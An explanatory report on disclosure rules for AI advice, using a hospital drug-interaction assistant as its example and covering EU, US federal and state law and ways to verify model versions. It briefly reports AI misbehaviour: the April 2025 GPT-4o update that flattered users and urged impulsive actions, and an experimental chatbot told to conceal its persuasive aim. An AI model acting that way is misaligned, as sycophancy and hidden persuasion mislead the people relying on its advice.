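# Transparency requirements for AI advice: disclosing versions, instructions, sources, confidence and reasoning, and whether users can use them

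## What can be disclosed about a piece of AI advice

An AI adviser is an AI system that advises a person, who then decides. Most now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People consult these advisers about medicines, contracts, pensions and public policy. The reply is usually a few fluent paragraphs, with little on the screen to show how it was produced.

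Transparency requirements normally oblige the provider or deployer of an AI system to disclose the model that produced an answer, its instructions, its sources, its level of confidence and its reasons for the answer. The provider makes the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, puts it to use. A company that offers its own chatbot to the public is both. The user is the person who reads the advice.

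### How an answer comes about

The running example is an imaginary assistant in a hospital pharmacy. Staff enter two medicines, and it tells them whether a patient may take both. Its design is partly based on a real system tested on 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*).

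AI advice starts with a trained model, which is a large file of numbers. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba that a hospital can run on its own server. They compressed it to about four bits per number and set the software to always pick the most probable token. Such choices can change answers, so "model version" here means the exact model and settings behind an answer, not the product name on the screen. Both exist before anyone asks a question. For research use, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) defines a full record as the model's name, exact version, settings, and any later modification, such as further training or compression.

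So does the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider or deployer gives the model before the user types anything. The Chinese hospital's prompt defined the model's role as an advisory tool that does not decide, listed nine things to check, supplied reference text with rules for the review, and fixed a format for the reply. Users rarely see any of this, though the same model can behave very differently under a different prompt.

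Many advisers then fetch documents. In Liu and colleagues' system, the software matched each drug's code to one of 583 database entries and pasted the relevant parts of the package insert into the prompt. The more common method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches by similarity of meaning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology assistant that works this way. It retrieves 50 candidate passages, and a separate model judges whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, that model rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. The ten best passages go to the answering model, which has instructions to use only those and to list the ones it used. "Sources" can therefore mean either the passages the software supplied, which it can log exactly, or the passages the model listed, which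 are part of its output. A model without retrieval can also list references, some of which may not exist.

Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that precedes the answer. Some are trained to do this, while others do it because of instructions in the prompt, as in the pharmacists' assistant of *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. Products often show only a summary of the trace, and the final reply may include a separate explanation. A trace or explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. One that is convincing but not faithful is merely plausible, and telling the two apart requires special tests.

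AI advice can come with two kinds of confidence, which may not agree. One is the token probability, the probability the model assigned to the words it produced, which the software can read as the model generates its answer. The other is a confidence stated in the reply, such as "95%" or "very likely", which the model generates like the rest of the text.

These five items differ in ways that matter when drafting a specification. The version and instructions are records that a provider or deployer can copy from a configuration file and an outsider can check. Together with the sources, they make up the provenance of the advice. A stated confidence or an explanation is further model output, and can be wrong in the same way as the answer it accompanies.

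### The same answer, bare and with disclosures

A patient takes simvastatin, a statin for high cholesterol, and now needs the antibiotic clarithromycin. The right advice is well established. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*, the combination is contraindicated, so the patient must stop simvastatin during the antibiotic course and can usually restart it as soon as the course ends. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, the liver enzyme that breaks simvastatin down, so the statin builds up in the blood and can damage muscle. The severe form of this damage, rhabdomyolysis, is rare but sometimes fatal. New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2014), warned that deaths were still occurring among patients who took simvastatin with interacting medicines.

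Without disclosures, the answer reads, "No. Stop simvastatin while the patient takes clarithromycin. Restart it when the course ends." With all five disclosures, the pharmacist sees the same answer with the following beside it.

| Disclosure | What the screen shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Qwen3-14B, 4-bit, most probable token; installed 3 November 2026 | Server configuration |
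| Instructions | "Advise, do not decide. Use only the supplied documents. If they do not cover the pair, refer the question to the duty pharmacist." | System prompt |
| Sources | Product information for both medicines; NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service guidance, simvastatin entry | Log of the lookup |
| Confidence | 95% | Text from the model |
| Explanation | Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up and can damage muscle. | Text from the model |

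A pharmacist who already knows whether two drugs can be taken together doesn't need the disclosures that accompany an assistant's answer. They matter when the pharmacist is unsure or the assistant is wrong. For example, simvastatin can be taken with amlodipine, a blood-pressure medicine, but UK government guidance, *Simvastatin*, limits the statin to 20 mg a day in that combination. An assistant that replied "No", or "Yes" without the limit, would be wrong, and its reply would look just as tidy as a correct one.

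Such errors are a realistic worry. Without the package inserts, the model that Liu and colleagues tested made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions, and 16 of those were invented drug interactions. The inserts cut the total to 10, of which 8 concerned interactions. The sample contained no clinically significant interaction, so the study can't show whether the system would have caught one. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) ran the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients through GPT-5 and got 726 alerts. UpToDate, the established reference tool, listed no interaction for 349 of them.

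### Three tests for a disclosure

The same three tests apply to every disclosure in the table: whether it is true, whether the user notices and understands it, and whether it improves the user's decision. A disclosure that passes one test can still fail the next.

A disclosure can be wrong or uninformative without users noticing. Ceylan and colleagues kept their prompt and settings constant for two weeks, but could not confirm that the same model had answered throughout because they had no access to the exact model identifier or to any changes the provider made. A pharmacy screen showing "GPT-5" during those weeks would have named the product correctly but given almost no information about the version. Citations fail when the cited passage doesn't contain the claim. The physicians who worked with the dermatology assistant judged that only 60.6% of its individual citations supported the answer.

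Even if 95 of every 100 answers marked 95% confident are right, the pharmacist may misread the figure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users and found several incompatible readings of a confidence percentage. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already "double-checked", so she didn't have to. A pharmacist who read it that way would fail to check the five answers in every hundred that are wrong. Interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 can't show how common each reading is, but they do show that an accurate number can mislead. Explanations can cause similar problems. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven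 people use a laptop-shopping chatbot that could explain its rankings on request. Several liked the idea of the explanation, but it caused the most severe usability problem in the study.

A disclosure can also be true, noticed and understood, yet change nothing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and 97.8% of them recalled it afterwards. Their attitudes moved 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points in the group without a label. The label probably made little difference because 98–99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. A banner reading "This answer comes from an AI" would be just as ineffective in the pharmacy, where staff opened the assistant on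 purpose.

Another group saw the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its persuasive aim, and their attitudes moved only 6.3 points. That is a large effect for a disclosure. It is weaker evidence that disclosure improves decisions, because the experiment measured how far people's attitudes moved but not whether they were right to move. The study also suggests that asking people what they remember can mislead researchers about whether they noticed a label, since 29.5% of the group without a label reported seeing one.

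### What counts as a better decision

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. A pharmacist may distrust the assistant but follow its advice because the queue is long. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when the assistant wrongly clears 40 mg of simvastatin with amlodipine and the pharmacist dispenses it. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice, as when the pharmacist dismisses the clarithromycin warning as another false alarm. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

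An overall acceptance rate doesn't distinguish under-reliance from over-reliance. The two junior pharmacists who worked with Liu and colleagues' system accepted 66 of its 77 alerts (86%). They overrode 1 of the 62 genuine alerts (under-reliance) and accepted 5 of the 15 false ones (over-reliance). Pharmacists working without the system wrongly flagged 9 acceptable prescriptions, compared with 5 with it, so some of the accepted false alerts may be mistakes that the pharmacists would have made alone.

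Final answers can't settle that question. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, simple agreement with an AI does not distinguish people who followed it from people who already thought the same. A common remedy is to record an answer before the advice appears and another one after. Chanda and colleagues did this with 46 physicians and 736 decisions, and computed two rates:

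- Among cases where the physician began wrong and the assistant was right, the share in which the physician switched to the assistant's answer: 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- Among cases where the physician began right and the assistant was wrong, the share in which the physician held firm: 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

With perfect reliance, physicians would adopt all of the assistant's correct advice and resist all of its wrong advice. When they judged that at least one citation supported the assistant's answer, they adopted correct advice in 93 of 121 cases, compared with 17 of 50 when none seemed to support it. But they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when at least one citation seemed supportive, compared with 23 of 25 when none did. Their average accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the advice and its citations, because the assistant was usually right.

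The harmful half of that result is based on 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves rated the citations, so a convincing wrong answer may have led them to rate its citations more highly. The pattern still seriously challenges the common assumption that showing a source encourages users to check it. Whether a hospital should accept the trade-off depends on how often its assistant is wrong and which mistakes hurt patients most.

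### Who the disclosure is for

The disclosures discussed so far are for the person making the decision, who has little time. Pharmacists using the system in the Chinese study spent an average of 1.12 minutes on each prescription. Two other audiences read disclosures under different conditions: the deployer's safety or purchasing staff, who choose the system and answer for it when something goes wrong, and outside auditors, who check the claims that providers and deployers make.

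*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 29% of end-users knew of system cards, the documents in which providers describe a system's testing and limits, compared with 73% of builders. When end-users picked the three most useful disclosures for a health question, 74% chose sources, 66% an explanation, 39% confidence and 9% the system prompt. Builders were asked to choose between models for a product, a task closer to a hospital's purchasing decision than to a pharmacist's query. The share of builders who picked at least one item such as an independent audit or training-data information rose from 56% for an everyday question to 77% for the health question.

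These are stated preferences, and people don't always use what they ask for. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot lacks confidence in its health advice, but asking for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. Low demand also doesn't prove that a disclosure is useless. Few end-users want to read a system prompt, but the large effect in the persuasion experiment came from showing people a system prompt that worked against them.

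The version line in the pharmacy table will rarely help a pharmacist decide about clarithromycin. It becomes essential if the assistant approves a dangerous drug combination and safety staff must find out who else received advice from the same version. They also need to know that the version will not change. Chanda and colleagues treated a stable version as a condition of clinical use, and ran their physician study on a model that a hospital can host and keep unchanged.

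An auditor also needs the full system prompt, the retrieval logs, and enough past answers to look for patterns. Some of that is too sensitive for a public page, and *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that deployers could reserve certain material, such as demographic data about users, for auditors and agencies. With that access, an auditor can check the 95% figure by collecting a few thousand answers that carried it and counting how many were right, which a pharmacist can't do at the counter.

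## What laws and purchasing rules require

In December 2026, the EU's AI law requires the maker of the pharmacy assistant to tell the pharmacist that its answers come from an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require the maker to tell the pharmacist anything else about the answers. European and American rules also cover accuracy, instructions, sources and explanations, but most require the information to be given to the organisation that buys the system, a regulator, or the person affected by a decision. For each rule, a compliance officer has to work out who must tell what to whom, and from what date.

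### EU duties that already apply

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for providers and deployers based on how risky a system is. These duties bind companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A hospital that builds its own assistant on an open model would normally be its provider as well as its deployer.

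*Article 50* of the amended EU AI Act contains the broadest disclosure duty. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and accessible and come no later than the first interaction. Providers can omit it only if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with AI.

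The European Commission reads that exception narrowly. It also applies the duty only to AI systems that are designed to allow a genuine two-way exchange and that communicate with a natural person without a human intermediary. Professionals count as natural persons, so unless the exception applies, the duty covers a pharmacist who types a question, but not a patient at the counter who receives the advice from the pharmacist.

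Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label experiment suggests that this notice does little for people who opened a chatbot on purpose. It is more useful in a pharmacy's online chat or on a phone line, where a customer could reasonably assume a human is answering.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as AI-generated. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. A mark could help a doctor tell whether AI wrote a paragraph of drug advice received by email, provided the doctor has a detector and the mark has survived copying. Article 50 does not require the mark to identify the model, its version or its instructions. The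 Commission exempts some output from marking, including source code, short strings of characters and data that passes only between machines.

Deployers who publish advice have a separate duty. A hospital that puts an AI-written page about statins on its website must disclose that AI generated the text, because public health is a matter of public interest. It can skip the disclosure if a person with relevant knowledge reviews the substance, not just the spelling, and someone holds editorial responsibility for the page.

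The European Commission has issued non-binding guidelines on these obligations. It approved their content on 20 July 2026, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) specified that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 23 language versions and described the guidelines as adopted.

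A voluntary code of practice covers marking and labelling. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged it adequate, and companies that don't sign may face more requests for information. But the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 state that signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. The code also doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI. Providers choose how to do that, with the guidelines as a reference.

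National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office takes over in some cases, chiefly when the same company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The AI Office would therefore normally oversee a developer's own public chatbot, and a national authority would normally oversee a hospital's assistant built on Alibaba's model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

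Article 4, which is also in force, affects whether users understand what a screen shows them. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and under the new text they don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. A hospital can comply by running a course, even if its pharmacists still don't know what "95%" on a screen means.

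### EU duties for high-risk systems, now postponed

The Act's more detailed disclosure rules apply only to high-risk systems. A system can qualify because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes judging creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. It can also qualify if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. A general chatbot that answers a consumer's question about a lease normally fits neither category, so its provider will not owe these disclosures even after they take effect.

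Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The later date would apply to an interaction checker that qualifies as a medical device and needs third-party assessment.

The duties may also be narrower than they look. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit the requirements, including the disclosure rules in Article 13, for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

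That exemption is hard to apply to AI advisers, because providers often replace the model or rewrite the system prompt while keeping the product's name. Whether the whole set of duties applies will depend on whether such a change is "significant". A provider without version records will struggle to argue that a change was or wasn't significant.

#### What the provider must tell the deployer

Under *Article 13*, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They go to the deployer, so in the pharmacy they would reach the hospital and not necessarily the pharmacist. They must include:

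- the system's intended purpose, and circumstances that could create risks;
- its expected level of accuracy, the metrics behind that figure, and anything foreseeable that could change it;
- where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output;
- any changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment, and the maintenance it needs, including software updates;
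- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs.

The accuracy figure describes the system as a whole. If the instructions state that the assistant was right about 95% of drug pairs in testing, that figure helps a hospital choose between products but doesn't help a pharmacist tell whether the answer about simvastatin is one of the wrong 5%. The phrase "where applicable" also weakens the requirement on explanation, because a provider whose system can't explain its output may have nothing to describe.

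Article 14, on human oversight, deals more directly with the person reading the advice. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. In a pharmacy, the overseer may well be the pharmacist. The article specifies what that person must be able to do, but not which facts the screen should show. A provider could meet it with a confidence figure, a list of missing inputs, good training material or some mixture.

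#### What the deployer must do and tell

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Harm may take longer to surface, so a hospital that wants to trace everyone who received advice from a faulty version should probably keep its logs for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

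Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. This notice covers only the use of the system, not how it reached its output.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure) and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank customer could use this right if an adviser turned them down because of an AI credit assessment. The right would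 not cover a patient whose pharmacist followed a faulty drug interaction checker if the checker is high-risk only as a medical device.

The start date of Article 86 is debatable. The article is in Chapter IX of the Act, outside the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The amended timetable does not mention Article 86. A deployer that uses AI for lending or hiring would be prudent to prepare explanations now.

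None of these articles entitles the person who reads an answer to the model version, the system prompt or a confidence figure for that answer. Annex IV of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include the version in technical documentation for authorities and assessment bodies. Separate rules require providers of general-purpose models to give information to the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model, but end users have no right to either set of documentation.

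### Explanations under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers systems whether or not they are classified as high-risk. Article 15(1)(h) covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

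The main question in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) was what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too high a risk. She asked how the company reached that result. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the information it supplied suggested her credit standing was very good.

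An Austrian court found that this broke the GDPR, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. A second court then appointed an expert, who proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule over about a year, so that she could check all this.

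The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach. It confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation, because they can't contest a decision they don't understand. But it held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to satisfy that right. The controller must describe the procedure and principles clearly enough for the person to tell which of their data it used, and how. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a bank might explain that it would have approved a loan if the applicant's existing debt payments had been €200 a month lower.

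The explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The woman had received an account that didn't match the refusal, and the court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the real result came about. In the terms used for AI advisers, the explanation must be faithful, not just plausible. That standard is hard to meet for a bank that asks a language model to write the reasons for a refusal.

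A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. The judgment rules out national laws that, as a rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The same procedure could presumably apply to a system prompt that shaped an automated decision about someone.

The GDPR right to an explanation applies to solely automated decisions, so it generally doesn't cover AI advice that leaves the decision to a person. But in *SCHUFA Holding*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The right could therefore also cover advice that staff nearly always follow. Where a person really does decide, Article 86 of the AI Act can fill part of the gap. It covers decisions based on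 a system's output, but applies only where other EU law gives no right to an explanation.

Both rights belong to the person affected by the decision, who may never see the AI system. A loan officer who relies on an AI credit assessment can't use either right to find out why the system recommended a refusal.

### US medical software that a professional can check

One US rule is aimed at the professional who reads the advice. In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees its makers from device regulation. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published in January by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains the agency's current reading of that exemption.

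Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional in prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth criterion, transparency, requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

To meet this requirement, a developer needs to give the professional the software's purpose, the inputs it uses and a plain-language account of its method and evidence. The output should also show which patient information the software had and which was missing. For example, the safe answer for a patient taking both simvastatin and amlodipine depends on the simvastatin dose. If nobody has entered it, "simvastatin dose missing" is more useful to the pharmacist than a general warning that AI can make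 mistakes.

The FDA also expects developers not to overload the professional with information, which discourages them from meeting the criterion by displaying everything. Software for time-critical decisions can't qualify, because the professional wouldn't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Routine dispensing is not an emergency, but it is done quickly, so a developer who relies on the exemption ought to check that actual users can review the basis in the time available.

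This rule comes closest of those here to requiring a disclosure that improves decisions. Its weakness is that people who can review a recommendation may not do so. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians could read the assistant's citations, but citations that seemed supportive made them worse at resisting wrong advice.

The rule is a condition for an exemption, not a general duty. A developer who fails the fourth criterion can still sell the software but has to treat it as a medical device. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients or caregivers, which stays under the FDA's existing device policies if it meets the definition of a device. A general chatbot that tells a patient to stop taking simvastatin therefore can't qualify for the exemption by showing its reasoning.

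### What US federal agencies must ask sellers

Large buyers can obtain disclosures that no general law requires. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) specifies what US federal agencies should request when they buy a large language model. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, issued it as memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. The memo covers new contracts from that date, and existing ones where practicable, but not national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

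Its purpose is as much political as technical, because it implements President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires models the government buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The disclosures are meant to let agencies check whether models follow those two principles, but several would be just as useful to a hospital.

Every agency must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
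- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results;
- resources that help end users, such as tutorials;
- a way for end users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency that needs more assurance can ask for a second, more detailed tier of disclosure. It covers system prompts, particularly those that govern how the model responds when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also covers content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and changes made to comply with foreign regulation. The agency can also ask a seller who is not the original developer to disclose any system prompts, filters or further training it added. This matters because many organisations buy a model through an intermediary, and the developer's documents won't describe what the intermediary changed.

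The detailed tier also mentions product features that make a model cite its sources or otherwise show where its output came from. The agency can ask whether the product has such a feature, but the memo does not require the model to cite anything. Neither tier explicitly requests a record of which version produced a given answer.

The principles touch on disclosure to users in two places. Models must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring stated confidence, but it calls for neither a number nor a test of whether the stated uncertainty is right. Developers must also not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompted them or they are "readily accessible" to the user. A developer can therefore comply with the second principle by making the judgement visible,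 though Vought does not say what that would look like on a screen.

The memo's enforcement clause may be the most useful part for other buyers. Agencies should identify the relevant disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a breach. A hospital could likewise make it a material requirement that the seller log the model version behind each answer and give notice before changing it. The memo also advises agencies, where practicable, not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, which a hospital would rarely need.

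### US state laws on AI advice

Some states require disclosure at the time a person receives advice. Utah's Senate Bill 226, which took effect in May 2025, requires people in licensed occupations to disclose prominently when a client is dealing with generative AI in a high-risk interaction. The definition of high risk refers to sensitive data and to personalised advice, including financial, legal and medical advice, that someone might use to make a significant decision.

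California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect on 1 January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to or speak with patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The contact instructions are more useful than the notice because they let a patient who doubts a message about statins, for example, ask a person about it.

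### Which disclosures the rules reach

The table shows what the rules above require for each of the five disclosures and the two forms of AI notice. Most of the entries for version, instructions and confidence are documents that a buyer or regulator reads before or after the advice is given. These documents can still be useful, since a hospital that learns of a poor test result can decline to buy. But a deployer that wants its staff to see the version or a confidence figure beside each answer will have to specify that in a contract or build it, because none of these rules requires it.

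| Disclosure | Rule and date | Who receives it | A document, or something the recipient can act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it is AI | AI Act, Article 50(1), since August 2026; Utah and California laws, since 2025 | The person interacting; clients and patients | A notice. California's also tells patients how to reach a human |
| Machine-readable mark | AI Act, Article 50(2), since August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Anyone with a detector | Usable with software, but shows only that AI was involved |
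| Version | AI Act, Annex IV, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities and assessment bodies | Document |
| Instructions | OMB M-26-04, detailed tier, since December 2025 | A federal agency that asks | Document |
| Sources | OMB M-26-04, detailed tier | A federal agency that asks | Document describing whether the product can cite sources |
| | FDA, fourth criterion, January 2026 guidance | Health professional | Usable: the basis for the recommendation, and missing inputs |
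| Confidence | AI Act, Article 13, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployer | Document giving accuracy for the whole system, not per answer |
| Explanation | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), since 2018 | Person subject to an automated decision | Usable: grounds for contesting the decision |
| | AI Act, Article 86, since August 2026 on its face | Person affected by an Annex III decision | Usable: the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
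| | FDA, fourth criterion, January 2026 guidance | Health professional | Usable: a plain-language account of the method and evidence |

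## Disclosing which model and version gave the advice

A deployer that wants to know which model version produced an answer needs a contract clause more specific than "state the model used". A supplier can satisfy that clause with "GPT-4o" or "Qwen3", but systems with the same name can behave quite differently.

### Why a product name does not identify what answered

A provider can replace a model without changing its name. In OpenAI's programming interface, "gpt-4o" was an alias that forwarded each request to whichever dated snapshot the company had chosen. It first pointed to a snapshot dated 13 May 2024 and later to one dated 6 August 2024. A hospital whose software requested "gpt-4o" would have got a different model after the switch without changing its code. Requesting a snapshot by its dated name avoids this, at least until the provider retires that snapshot.

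One name can also cover several models at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them based on the question. ChatGPT switched users to smaller versions once they reached a usage limit. Two pharmacists who asked about the same drug pair on the same afternoon could therefore have received answers from different models.

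Even an exact model name leaves out how the provider runs the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described a fault that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August 2025. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Some users got worse answers for weeks, even though a label reading "Claude Sonnet 4" would have been accurate throughout.

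Many customers use open models through another company, a hosting firm that runs the published model file on its own computers and charges by the token. The firm can cut its costs by compressing the file, but the customer sees only the model's name and the text it produces.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented silent change was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began to roll out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over giving good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about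 24 hours.

In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. Someone who asked on the Saturday whether to stop taking a medicine may have got noticeably worse advice than someone who asked on the Wednesday, and the model name would not help anyone tell the two answers apart afterwards.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The company's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the model anyway.

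OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had given too little detail about what it had changed. It promised to announce future updates whether or not it thought they were subtle. This is sensible, because OpenAI had just misjudged which changes users would notice. A contract that requires notice only of "material" changes leaves the same judgement to the supplier, so it is safer to require dated notice of every change.

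### Testing whether a host serves the model it advertises

A buyer can test whether a host is running the model it claims to run. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical comparison between the host's replies and those from a reference copy of the model, which anyone can run if the developer has published the file. The tester sends both the same prompts with the same settings, collects several replies to each prompt, and checks whether the two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source.

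A single pair of replies proves nothing, since most models choose their words partly at random. The test therefore compares whole collections of replies, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are replies from the reference copy, y and y′ are replies from the host, and k is a score for how closely two replies match, position by position. If the host runs the same model, its replies match the reference replies about as closely as the reference replies match one another, so the result is close to zero. If the host runs a different model, the last term shrinks and the result grows. The tester then estimates how large the result would get by chance if both sets of replies came from the same model, and flags a difference only when the result is above that level.

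Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had deliberately altered, for example by compressing them or training them further. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations. They then applied it to commercial hosts of four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 services, 11 produced text that differed detectably from the output of the files Meta had released.

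That result doesn't show that 11 hosts were cheating. Compression, a different software library or an honest mistake in the settings can each make a host fail, and the test doesn't identify the cause. A pass doesn't prove much on its own either, since a detection rate of 77.4% means the test misses nearly a quarter of altered models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text are even less effective when a host uses a subtly compressed model or sends only some requests to a cheaper one. Token probabilities give a stronger test, but many hosts don't release them.

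A hospital that rents Qwen3-14B from a hosting firm can still afford to run the method every month. It needs a reference copy on a rented machine and a fixed list of prompts. If the test fails, the hospital has good reason to ask the host which file, compression and settings it uses. With a closed model, no one outside the provider has the file, so the hospital can only compare this month's replies with last month's. That can reveal a change, but it can't show which month's model was the one advertised.

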